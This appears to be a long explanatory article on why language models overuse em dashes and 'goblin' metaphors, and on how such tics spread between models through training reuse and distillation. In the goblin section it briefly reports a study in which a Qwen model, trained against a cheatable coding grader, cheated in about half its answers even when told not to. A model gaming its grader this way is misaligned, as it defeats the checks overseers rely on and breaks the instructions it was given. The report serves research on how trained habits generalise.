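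The spacing around the dashes also changed. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost always put the dash directly between two words, whereas GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 put spaces around about half of their dashes. Keleher noticed that these two models seem to use one style throughout each message. A penalty on dashes alone would have lowered the count without affecting the spacing, so OpenAI probably changed something else too, such as the example answers.

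In the formula for selection in human language, a rare variant's rate changes by a factor of about $e^s$ per generation. If the number of places where a dash could go stays the same, then $s$ was about 2.3 for Goedecke's tenfold rise, 0.9 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and −2.0 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Stigma should produce such a reversal. 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* dates the public's discovery of the habit to around 2024, when young internet users began calling the mark the "ChatGPT hyphen". The rate kept rising until GPT-4.1, so the complaints came before the fall but did not reduce the habit immediately.

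Scientific papers offer indirect evidence that the first ChatGPT models rarely used em dashes. In *em—ergence of the em—dash*, Czuma (2026) examined the discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints. The share containing at least one em dash stayed near 4% through 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, then reached 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. Czuma attributes the delay to gradual adoption and improving technology. But Bentley and colleagues' index of AI-associated writing had already risen sharply on arXiv in early 2023, so many researchers were probably using AI tools by then. Their papers would still have contained few em dashes if GPT-3.5 rarely wrote them.

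### Ordinary text and saving tokens

The simplest explanation is that models copy the punctuation of their training text. Whether this explains the em dash's rise depends on how often people use em dashes, and estimates vary widely.

| Human writing | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Web pages, 2023–2024 (Pew Research Center) | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Leading Substack essays before ChatGPT (Brewster (2026)) | about 1 |
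| General English in recent decades (a study that Goedecke cites) | 2.5 to 2.75 |
| Eight published essays (Freeburg) | 3.23 on average, from 0.33 to 17.12 |

GPT-4.1 uses em dashes about twenty times as often as an ordinary web page, but its rate is still within the range of published essayists. GPT-4o's rate is close to the essayists' average. GPT-3.5's is a tenth of GPT-4o's, or about 0.4 per 1,000 words, which is typical of the web, so ordinary text could explain it. Ordinary text probably doesn't explain a tenfold rise one or two generations later, unless the training text had changed a great deal.

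Other explanations concern how models generate text. In *The Optionality Trap*, Lamba suggests that a dash keeps a model's options open, because either an elaboration or a new point can follow. Goedecke objects that other punctuation marks are just as flexible. He is also unconvinced that dashes save tokens. A dash can replace a connective such as ", therefore", but in "it's not X — it's Y" a comma would be equally short. In one experiment, models paraphrased sentences containing em dashes, and the paraphrases were longer. Goedecke points out that paraphrases of any sentence may tend to be longer, so the experiment needed a comparison group of sentences without dashes.

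Both ideas also apply to every model that writes one token at a time, including GPT-3.5, which did not have the habit, and Meta's Llama 3 models. Freeburg found no em dashes in about 40,000 words of the Llama 3 models' essays. A general advantage of the dash could at most make the habit easier to acquire.

The chief executive of the publishing site Medium has reportedly suggested that his site is responsible for models' em dashes, because it converts double hyphens into em dashes and developers valued its articles as training text. Goedecke replies that this would explain which character a model uses for a dash, but not why it uses dashes so often.

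### Raters' English and old books

The dialect explanation for "delve" does not seem to extend to the em dash. Raters in Nigeria or Kenya might have favoured answers with em dashes if they were used to seeing many of them. But Goedecke found only 0.22 per 1,000 words in a collection of Nigerian English, about a twelfth of the 2.5 to 2.75 in general English. Raters who preferred familiar punctuation would then have made em dashes rarer.

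That comparison is uncertain because the two figures come from different collections, and some collections alter punctuation. Czuma found, for example, that PubMed preserved typographic punctuation in only about 0.6% of abstracts. Nigerian writers may therefore use more dashes than Goedecke's count suggests, and 0.22 is not so far below the rate on ordinary web pages. But the dialect explanation requires Nigerian English to have unusually many dashes, and these figures give no evidence that it does.

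Goedecke thinks the em dash rose because developers ran short of high-quality text and began scanning printed books, many of them from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Court filings show that Anthropic started scanning in February 2024. Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In the punctuation study he cites, dash use peaked around 1860 at about 3.5 per 1,000 words, roughly 30% above the modern rate.

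The timing fits, but even at its peak, dash use in ordinary prose was too low to explain the models' rates. A model that used dashes as often as average prose from 1860 would use fewer than GPT-4o and only a third as many as GPT-4.1. Some novels have far more. Figures from 99% Invisible work out to 4.5 dashes per 1,000 words in *Oliver Twist*, 7.8 in *Moby-Dick* and 11.1 in *Jane Eyre*. But even if half of a model's training text had dashes as often as *Moby-Dick* and the other half resembled the web, the average would be only about 4.1, the same as GPT-4o's rate. Old novels surely make up much less than half.

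Books could influence a model's essays more than their share of the training text suggests, because models do not simply reproduce the average of that text. Goedecke admits two other difficulties. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it began scanning books, and if it started before GPT-3.5, the explanation fails. He also wonders why a model would pick up the dashes of Melville's era without sounding like Melville in other ways.

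### Markdown in disguise

Freeburg's explanation starts with Markdown, a way of formatting plain text in which hash signs mark headings, asterisks mark bold type and hyphens begin list items. Developers train models on software documentation and technical forums, which are full of Markdown and use dashes of various kinds to separate one unit from the next. Freeburg argues that models learn to mark boundaries with dashes and carry this habit into prose. A model told to write without Markdown drops its headings and lists but can keep the em dash, which is also normal punctuation. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit.

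Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash has no function in Markdown. For the theory to hold, models must generalise from hyphens and horizontal rules to a different character with a different use. Goedecke's objection to typographic explanations also applies here, since training on many lists would not necessarily teach a model to interrupt its sentences.

To test the theory, Freeburg had twelve models from five developers write essays, about 240,000 words in total, with and without an instruction to use only flowing prose and no Markdown. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1 had the highest rate at 10.62 dashes per 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.6 was next at 9.09, while DeepSeek V3 was at 6.95 and two Llama models were at zero. The instruction removed nearly all the formatting from every model's essays, but its effect on dashes varied. The rate fell only to 9.10 for GPT-4.1 and 5.41 for DeepSeek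 V3, but it fell to 0.19 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.53 to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A second experiment on four of the models added an explicit ban on em dashes.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown and no em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

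When Freeburg told GPT-4.1 to write no dashes, it still wrote a third of its usual number. The habit was stronger in longer texts. In essays of up to 5,000 words on three topics, GPT-4.1 used 14.03 dashes per 1,000 words without restrictions and 6.97 under the ban. Freeburg suggests that long texts need more transitions, but more transitions would raise the number of dashes, not necessarily their density.

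These results show that models differ greatly in how well they follow instructions about punctuation. They are weaker evidence that Markdown causes the dashes. The survival of dashes in GPT-4.1 fits the theory, but any entrenched habit might survive an instruction that doesn't mention it. In Claude Opus 4.6, the dashes almost disappeared along with the formatting. The two may be connected, or the request for "flowing prose" may have prompted a different style. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to refute, because it can explain a high rate as the effect of Markdown amplified by post-training and a low rate as the result of post-training that suppressed the habit.

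The unrestricted essays provide some support for a connection. Across the twelve models, the rates of formatting and of dashes correlate at about 0.57, and both were lower in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-4.1. But Claude Opus 4.6 used many dashes and little formatting, while GPT-4o Mini used far more formatting and fewer than half as many dashes. A correlation of this size is not conclusive with only twelve models, several of them from the same developer. It could also arise because raters who like visibly organised answers reward both features.

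Freeburg's only test of a base model uses even less data. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the post-trained version wrote none in 9,241. If both versions used the mark equally often, all four dashes would still fall in the base model's text by chance about one time in twenty. The base model's rate, 0.49 per 1,000 words, is also almost exactly that of ordinary web pages. Freeburg interprets it as a latent tendency that Markdown instilled, but a model that simply copied web text would produce the same rate.

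### "Users liked it"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a much simpler explanation in This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), a July episode of the comedian Theo Von's podcast. When Von asked about ChatGPT's "hyphen thing", Altman said that an OpenAI team works out how the model should behave, and that "a lot of users like em dashes. So we added more em dashes". He now thought there were too many, found the habit annoying and expected to fix it very soon.

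This is the only direct testimony from a developer about the cause, and it fits the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. But Altman gave it offhand at the end of a long interview and did not say how the company "added" dashes. The team could have written them into example answers or rewarded them during reinforcement learning. It could also have chosen model versions that users rated highly, and users may have liked something else about those versions, such as a conversational tone, that happened to come with more dashes. A direct test of whether users prefer dashes would ask them to choose between answers that differ only in punctuation.

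Goedecke considers a version of this explanation plausible. If dashes make an answer sound more conversational, raters may have preferred answers with more of them, and each round of training would have increased the number further. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI setting a policy on punctuation. The training text wouldn't need to contain unusually many dashes either, because selection can make a mark common even if the model starts out using it only as often as ordinary web text does.

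### Obeying a ban

In November 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users told it to in their custom instructions, which apply to all of a user's conversations. Lamba quotes him calling this a "small-but-happy win". In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, a post on the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI executive Simo admitted that the model had sometimes kept using em dashes after users told it not to, and promised that it would now follow instructions over many turns.

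The announcement was about whether ChatGPT obeys a request to avoid em dashes, not how many it writes by default. News coverage could blur this difference, as when Heise online's *Sam Altman* reported in its headline that ChatGPT "uses fewer em dashes". A model could obey every ban and still use ten dashes per 1,000 words when there is no ban, much as Claude Opus 4.6 does. By GPT-5.4, however, OpenAI's models had improved in both respects. Freeburg's essays from GPT-5.4 contained no dashes under a ban and few without one. Freeburg takes the lower default as a sign that OpenAI had identified and addressed the habit. This seems likely given Altman's promise, but the essays cannot show what the company changed.

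### Models since mid-2026

Em dash counts for newer models are scarce. NC Bench (2026), a test of creative writing, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a long list of style rules that included a ban on em dashes. The model's story got a perfect score on the check for excess em dashes and semicolons. This shows that the model followed the rule in one story, but not how often it uses em dashes by default.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, gives no dash count for GPT-6 Astra. Its suggested prompt against stock phrases forbids "delve" and "This isn't about X. It's about Y." but doesn't mention em dashes, perhaps because the company no longer considers them a common complaint. The guide also says the model tends to use lists, tables and Markdown, which would allow a new test of Freeburg's theory. In Freeburg's essays, GPT-5.4 used no Markdown and few dashes. If the two habits are connected,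 GPT-6 Astra should use more dashes than GPT-5.4, unless OpenAI has trained it specifically to avoid them.

The change in Anthropic's models seems narrower, affecting code comments but not chat. Lalitm, in *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, searched a personal archive of programming sessions. In one session where the user switched from Claude Fable to Claude Opus 5, Fable wrote 11 em dashes in code comments and Opus 5 wrote 36 double hyphens. In chat, Opus 5 used as many em dashes as earlier models. These are one person's records, but they suggest that Opus 5 still uses dashes in code comments and types them as double hyphens.

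### Comparing developers

So far, the decline has occurred mainly in OpenAI's models. In Keleher's test, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still used about seven dashes per 1,000 words. Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama models have low rates, but nobody has shown that earlier versions used more. Llama 4 Maverick wrote no em dashes in Keleher's test, but it used the shorter en dash in the same way about twice per 1,000 words.

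Post-training is the most likely source of these differences, because explanations that apply equally to every model cannot account for a range from zero to more than ten. Old books and Markdown may have given models some dashes for post-training to amplify, but ordinary web text may have been enough for that, and neither books nor Markdown explains why the dashes became so frequent. The evidence for user preference as a cause is strongest for OpenAI, because its chief executive described that preference and dash use fell after he promised a fix. The same cause cannot be assumed for Anthropic or DeepSeek, whose models could have acquired the habit from their own raters, from the example answers chosen for training, or partly from text written by other models.

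The missing evidence is a comparison of a dash-heavy model before and after post-training. Freeburg could make this comparison only for Llama, which uses no dashes, and writes that base models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are not public, but DeepSeek has released the base version of V3. If that model uses dashes at about the rate found on the web, post-training created most of DeepSeek's dash use. If it already uses six or seven per 1,000 words, the cause lies in the pretraining text, and the explanations based on books, Markdown and text from other models would be worth re-examining.

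## How did one reward signal fill ChatGPT's answers with goblins?

In its account of 29 April 2026, OpenAI traces the goblins in ChatGPT's answers to a reward for playful writing in one optional setting. OpenAI used its own training records to investigate, whereas outsiders have had to infer the causes of "delve" and the em dash mostly from what models write.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, though it says the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked them to check for those words too. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.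 For a rare word, they correspond to selection strengths $s$ of about 1.0 and 0.4 in a single generation.

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise in goblin mentions, and users noticed. In the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained of seeing "goblin" in almost every conversation, with examples such as "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast" and "hiding exclusions like little goblins".

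OpenAI investigated again and found that the creatures were especially common in answers to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". It retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers dropped. GPT-5.5 then mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

### One setting, two thirds of the goblins

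A ChatGPT personality is a system prompt that changes how the model writes. Nerdy's prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other settings produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions, so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins on average:

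$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the gap alone does not show that a reward was the cause, because the prompt itself includes an instruction to use playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more often about fantasy games.

With a gap this large, more people choosing Nerdy could also raise ChatGPT's total goblin mentions without any change in the model. On these figures, ChatGPT as a whole mentioned goblins 2.9 times as often as it would have if every response had come from the other settings. OpenAI does not say how Nerdy's share changed around the launch of GPT-5.1, so some of the 175% rise may have come from more people choosing Nerdy.

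### Comparing answers to the same task

Goblins had become more common from release to release, so OpenAI suspected that its personality training was amplifying them. Staff used Codex to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither word.

In a made-up example, the model explains recursion twenty times during training. The four explanations that mention a goblin get an average reward of 0.72, and the other sixteen average 0.68, so the goblin explanations have an uplift of 0.04. Because all twenty answers are to the same task, the difference can't come from goblins appearing more often in easier tasks.

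The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out at once because it tended to score answers that mentioned creatures higher, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, about half the datasets would show a positive uplift. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. Even then, chance would produce 16 or more positive datasets only about 1.3% of the time. A search through many reward signals will occasionally turn up such a result by luck, but coincidence is unlikely here because this signal belonged to the same personality that produced most of the goblins.

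The 76.2% figure does not measure how large the advantage was. The advantage could have been small, because reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a small bonus.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured goblins themselves or the playfulness of the answers that mentioned them. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, so training would have made goblins more common in either case. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but it doesn't report testing this by replacing the goblin in each answer with an equally playful image and scoring the answer again.

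OpenAI also doesn't explain why creatures scored so well. A commenter in pants2's thread suggested that expressions like "gremlins in the machine" are efficient because one word conveys that a system has hidden and unpredictable complications. Programmers have also used such images for decades. A reader of *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from late April 2026, quoted an early Unix manual in which "a gnome deep in the system" collects what the user types. Models would have learned many such metaphors in pretraining, which the reward could then reinforce.

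### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it did not obviously explain goblins in other answers. OpenAI therefore tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose in answers with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins went from 2% to 6%, the share of other answers mentioning them might have gone from 0.02% to almost 0.06%.

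If training raised the model's score for "goblin" by about the same amount in every context, the word's frequency should rise by about the same proportion in each. Adding a fixed amount $\delta$ to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about $e^{\delta}$, whether the word was fairly common in that context or almost absent.

But if both rates grew by the same factor, this training barely changed the ratio between them. So although the 78-fold gap led OpenAI to the right reward, most of the gap probably came from something else, such as the wording of the prompt, the questions Nerdy users asked or an earlier round of training.

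Habits learned under one prompt do not always spread this way. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught a goblin habit to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had a language model write answers that always included the word "goblin", then used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate copy of each model on these answers under each of 15 system prompts. They defined narrowness as the rate of goblin mentions under the training prompt minus the average rate under other prompts. Narrowness is high when the habit stays largely confined to the training prompt.

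When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others, a difference of only 9.6 points. When it was a "Playful Mentor" prompt, based on the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, the difference was 61.9 points.

Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, which is how a model answers without special instructions. They propose that this persona influences answers to every prompt, so a habit spreads when training changes it, but not when training changes only a more specialised persona. To test this, they measured before training how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. Across goblins and three other behaviours, greater distance tended to go with less spread, with a correlation between distance and narrowness of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

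Earlier training can help a habit rewarded under Nerdy spread to other prompts, although this evidence alone suggests it would stay mostly in Nerdy. When the researchers first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then taught it again under a different prompt, the average difference fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. The second round increased goblin mentions about equally across prompts, which resembles what OpenAI saw. ChatGPT's ordinary answers may therefore have picked up a little of the habit in one generation, making it easier for the Nerdy reward to spread it in the next.

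Reinforcement learning may also spread habits more readily than SFT does. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen on coding problems under a "Programmer" prompt, with a grader that the model could cheat. Afterwards, the model cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. They did not repeat the goblin experiment with reinforcement learning, so it remains unclear which explanation applies to ChatGPT.

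### The feedback loop

OpenAI describes a five-step loop in which a reward for one style can make a word common across model generations. The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

| Step | What OpenAI reports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | It designed a reward to encourage Nerdy | Known, since OpenAI built it |
| Some of the rewarded answers contain the tic | Creature answers scored higher in 76.2% of datasets | Measured |
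| The tic becomes more common in rollouts | Mentions rose during training, with and without the prompt | Rise measured, cause inferred |
| Rollouts become SFT examples | Many examples for GPT-5.5 contained "goblin" or "gremlin" | Words found, but no count given and their origin inferred |
| The next model uses the tic more readily | GPT-5.5 used it more than GPT-5.4, even without Nerdy | Rise measured, cause inferred |

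The last step relies more on inference than the others. GPT-5.5's use of creature words is good evidence that the habit could persist without the Nerdy prompt, but the words could have come from SFT examples, the reward itself or both. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI does not say whether this training included the Nerdy reward.

GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. By the takeoff condition derived earlier, copying SFT examples without any preference would at best keep a rare word at the same level, so something probably still favoured the creatures. The reward may still have been active, or whoever chose the SFT examples may have preferred lively answers.

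### The remedies

OpenAI changed the product, the reward and the data. Retiring Nerdy affected released models immediately. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds without any retraining. The drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking therefore does not show that the model itself had lost the tendency to mention them.

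The other two changes affected only later training. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees who tested it in Codex immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins.

OpenAI therefore told the model in Codex's instructions to avoid them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) published the wording on 28 April, a day before the company's explanation. The instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other creature that is not "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI's explanation lists the same six creatures as tic words. The command to undo the ban deletes every line that mentions goblins from the instructions and starts Codex with the rest.

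The ban did not cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026), published on 5 May, gives examples including "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". Its author added "And don't mention goblins!" to ChatGPT's custom instructions. If the author was using GPT-5.5, it is unsurprising that goblins kept appearing, because OpenAI had not retrained that model.

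It may be possible to keep a personality's habits out of other answers without retiring the personality. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to mention goblins under the "helpful assistant" prompt and, during training, penalized it for changing how it answered without a system prompt. The penalty reduced mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. OpenAI does not say whether it has tried anything similar.

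### What outsiders could check

The best independent confirmation comes from Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. According to the post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, Arena published a plot of how often GPT models had used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words over time, and said the plot confirmed the phenomenon. Arena also said it did not tell the models to avoid creatures, so its data reflect GPT-5.5 without the Codex ban. The post gives no numbers from the plot.

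The post's author ran a small test through OpenAI's API, using a high reasoning setting and repeating each prompt ten times, and found very few goblins in GPT-5.5's answers. One prompt, sent without a system prompt, asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. When the author asked what the models would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins in one of ten answers, and the three later models never did.

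The author first took these results as evidence that training on human feedback had no effect, but later added a link to OpenAI's account and conceded that the blogger Scott Alexander had been right. Alexander had guessed that a couple of raters loved goblin imagery and that some quirk of training exaggerated their influence. OpenAI confirmed that training had exaggerated a preference for goblins, but it attributed that preference to a reward designed for a personality and did not mention raters' tastes.

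The test probably missed the habit because it used prompts for single words and topics, while the complaints were mostly about metaphors in explanations and advice. Ten answers are also too few to detect an uncommon habit. If a model mentioned goblins in 5% of its answers, ten answers would contain none about 60% of the time.

OpenAI's text gives no absolute rates, so it is hard to say how common the habit was. A 175% rise could mean going from 1 answer in 100,000 to 2.75 in 100,000, or from 1 in 100 to 2.75 in 100. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, also notes that the text has no confidence intervals and no breakdown by type of task.

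The published shares give a rough upper limit on how often goblins appeared in other settings. If Nerdy answers averaged at most one goblin each, answers in other settings averaged at most one per 78 answers. A conversation with twenty such answers would then have at most about a 23% chance of including a goblin. So although pants2 estimated that over half of ChatGPT's conversations contained the words, that was probably not typical for people using other settings.

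Bogdanovici also points out that OpenAI does not say how much of the effect came from the Nerdy prompt, the reward model, the SFT examples or users who imitated the model. OpenAI could separate the effects of training with an ablation, retraining the model once without the Nerdy reward, once without the SFT examples that contain creature words, and once without either, then comparing all three versions with the original. Without such a test, OpenAI's evidence strongly suggests that the reward contributed to the goblins, but cannot show how many there would have been without it.

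Later models provide a weaker test, because OpenAI changes many things between generations. The GPT-6 models came out in September 2026, several months after the company found the cause, but no goblin count for them seems to be public. In their October review, Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of tics in any of the newest models. OpenAI's September note on the writing of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna gives selected examples of stock terminology and awkward phrasing, but no rates. The review describes user complaints about GPT-6 Astra's dense wording and repeated explanations, but none about creatures. This is weak evidence that goblins have become less common, since the review covers only a handful of posts about that model.

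## How do tics pass from one model to another?

A tic can reach a new model through several kinds of training text. Developers reuse answers from their own earlier models, as OpenAI did with answers that mentioned goblins. They can also train a model on a rival's answers, a form of distillation. And they collect web pages for pretraining, and people now write many of those pages with a model's help.

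A tic can also pass through a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, rather than through text. Anyone can download an open model's weights and train them further, and the new model starts out with the old one's habits. Most open models begin this way, according to Ritch (2026) in *Spanner*. When two models write alike, one may descend from the other, they may have learned from the same text, or their developers may have rewarded the same things.

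### Reusing a developer's own answers

The goblin tic is the clearest documented case of this route, because OpenAI found the words in its own SFT examples. Outsiders usually can't search a developer's training data, so they compare finished models.

Ritch did this with two measures. *PhyloLM* (2024) gives models the same prompts and measures how much their continuations differ. Ritch's own measure compares the models' weights instead. It is 0 for identical models and about 1.57 for unrelated ones. The table gives the median distance for each kind of model pair.

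| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Distance in weights | Distance in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is a fine-tuned version of the other | 59 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Trained separately by the same developer | 3,807 | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Trained separately by different developers | 2,625 | 1.57 | 1.16 |
| One is a pruned version of the other | 3 | 1.06 | 2.84 |
| One is a pruned version, then trained by distillation | 2 | 1.57 | 0.44 |

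Models from the same developer write more alike than models from different developers, even when their weights are unrelated. Training one model on another's answers could explain this, but so could shared pretraining text, raters or reward signals.

The last two rows are more direct evidence that a model's outputs can pass on its way of writing. Pruning a model (removing parts to make it smaller) left its writing very unlike the original's. When developers followed pruning with distillation, the outputs were close to the original's, although the weights looked unrelated. But there are only five such pairs, and they involve different models. *PhyloLM* compares continuations of only a few tokens, so it measures general similarity rather than particular tics.

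### Imitating a rival

In 2023 several groups tried to catch up with ChatGPT by training open models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much these models learned. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT answers that people had posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

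On tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. When the researchers asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, their best imitator wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

The crowd workers' ratings levelled off quickly as the researchers added more ChatGPT answers, which suggests that a model can pick up a style from fairly few examples. Imitators can also copy ability. When Gudibande and colleagues trained one on about 6,000 examples that all concerned factual questions, its accuracy on such questions came close to ChatGPT's. But a developer who distils a rival's model to gain an ability will probably get its style first. The researchers judged style as a whole and did not count words, so their work doesn't show how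 completely an imitator copies any one tic.

### How to build a slop profile

If imitators copy style, then shared phrases might reveal whose answers a developer used. Sam Paech, an independent developer, looks for such phrases by building a slop profile of each model, a list of the words and phrases it uses far more than human writers do. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, explain the method. They have a model respond to a large set of creative writing prompts. For each word or phrase $p$, they divide its frequency in the model's stories by its frequency in human writing:

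$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

The profile consists of the 120 words with the highest ratios, the top 40 two-word phrases and the top 40 three-word phrases. The researchers drop common grammatical words before counting phrases, so "voice barely above a whisper" becomes "voice barely whisper". They also require a pattern to appear in answers to at least three prompts, because otherwise a single story could fill the list with its hero's name.

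Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as human writers. The exact figure means little, because almost no human writers use the name and dividing by a number close to zero gives an erratic result. So when Paech and colleagues compare two models, they use the order of the words on each model's list rather than the ratios.

The lists overlap a great deal. Of 67 models, 66 had "flickered" in their profile and 46 had "voice barely whisper". Some of the overlap in single words comes from comparing the models' stories with general human writing, since novelists use "muttered", "nodded" and "whispered" more than journalists do. The human baseline for phrases is Reddit fiction and old books, so the overlap in phrases is better evidence of a shared habit.

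### From profiles to family trees

Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* can turn the profiles into a family tree in two ways. Hierarchical clustering joins the two models with the most similar lists, treats them as one, and repeats this until it has joined all the models. Parsimony, which biologists use to reconstruct the descent of species, looks for the tree that needs the fewest changes. The toolkit runs it with the biology program PHYLIP.

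Suppose models A and B overuse "tapestry", while C and D don't. A tree that groups A with B needs only one change, in which a common ancestor of A and B acquired the word. A tree that groups A with C needs two. The program adds up the changes for every word and chooses the tree with the lowest total. A word that every model overuses, or every model except one, adds the same amount to all possible trees. "Flickered" therefore doesn't help show which of the 67 models are related.

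Trees built from models' outputs recover some known relationships. *PhyloLM* reconstructed the history of part of the Mistral family correctly except for the position of the root. *LLM DNA* (2025) describes a tree that roughly followed the order in which models came out, although the method had no access to release dates. But in Ritch's larger test, a tree based on *PhyloLM* distances correctly separated only 20 of 49 known groups, each consisting of a model and its descendants, compared with 35 for a tree based on weights.

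These methods produce a tree from any set of distances, even if the models didn't develop in a treelike way. Ritch therefore checked how well the distances fit a tree. There are three ways to divide four models into two pairs. For each way, add the distance within one pair to the distance within the other, and call the three sums $S_1 \ge S_2 \ge S_3$. On a perfect tree the two largest sums are always equal, so the following score is 0:

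$$\delta = \frac{S_1 - S_2}{S_1 - S_3}$$

Sums of 10, 10 and 6 give a score of 0, and sums of 10, 8 and 6 give 0.5. Among models in the same documented lineage, the average score was 0.03 for distances in weights and 0.27 for distances in outputs. Across all lineages, the average for outputs was 0.36. Either random variation in the sampled answers or mixing, in which a model learns from the outputs of several unrelated models, would raise the score.

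Languages pose the same problem. English and German share an ancestor, but English has borrowed so many French words that a tree based on vocabulary alone might put it too close to French. Ritch compares the merging and splicing of models to hybridisation and to the transfer of genes between unrelated organisms, and concludes that the lineages of language models "are not trees".

In *Antislop*, Paech and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 12B to avoid the phrases in its profile. Although the copy descends directly from Gemma, it was closer to human authors in their tree than any other model they tested. A slop tree is therefore a good summary of which models write alike, but explaining why they do requires other evidence.

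### Did DeepSeek switch from ChatGPT to Gemini?

The best-known use of this method concerns R1-0528, a 2025 update of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. iAfrica reports that Paech found its phrasing similar to that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He suggested on X that DeepSeek had switched from synthetic data written by OpenAI's models to data written by Gemini. The developer of another evaluation tool, SpeechMap, thought R1-0528's reasoning traces also looked like Gemini's.

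DeepSeek had faced similar suspicions before. Its V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, and OpenAI had told the Financial Times that it linked DeepSeek to distillation. V3's mistake is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because the web contains many conversations in which the assistant says it is ChatGPT.

The change between versions is stronger evidence. Web text changes gradually, so it is unlikely to have shifted a model from one rival's phrasing to another's within a few months. If both versions came from the same base model, new web text could not have caused the change.

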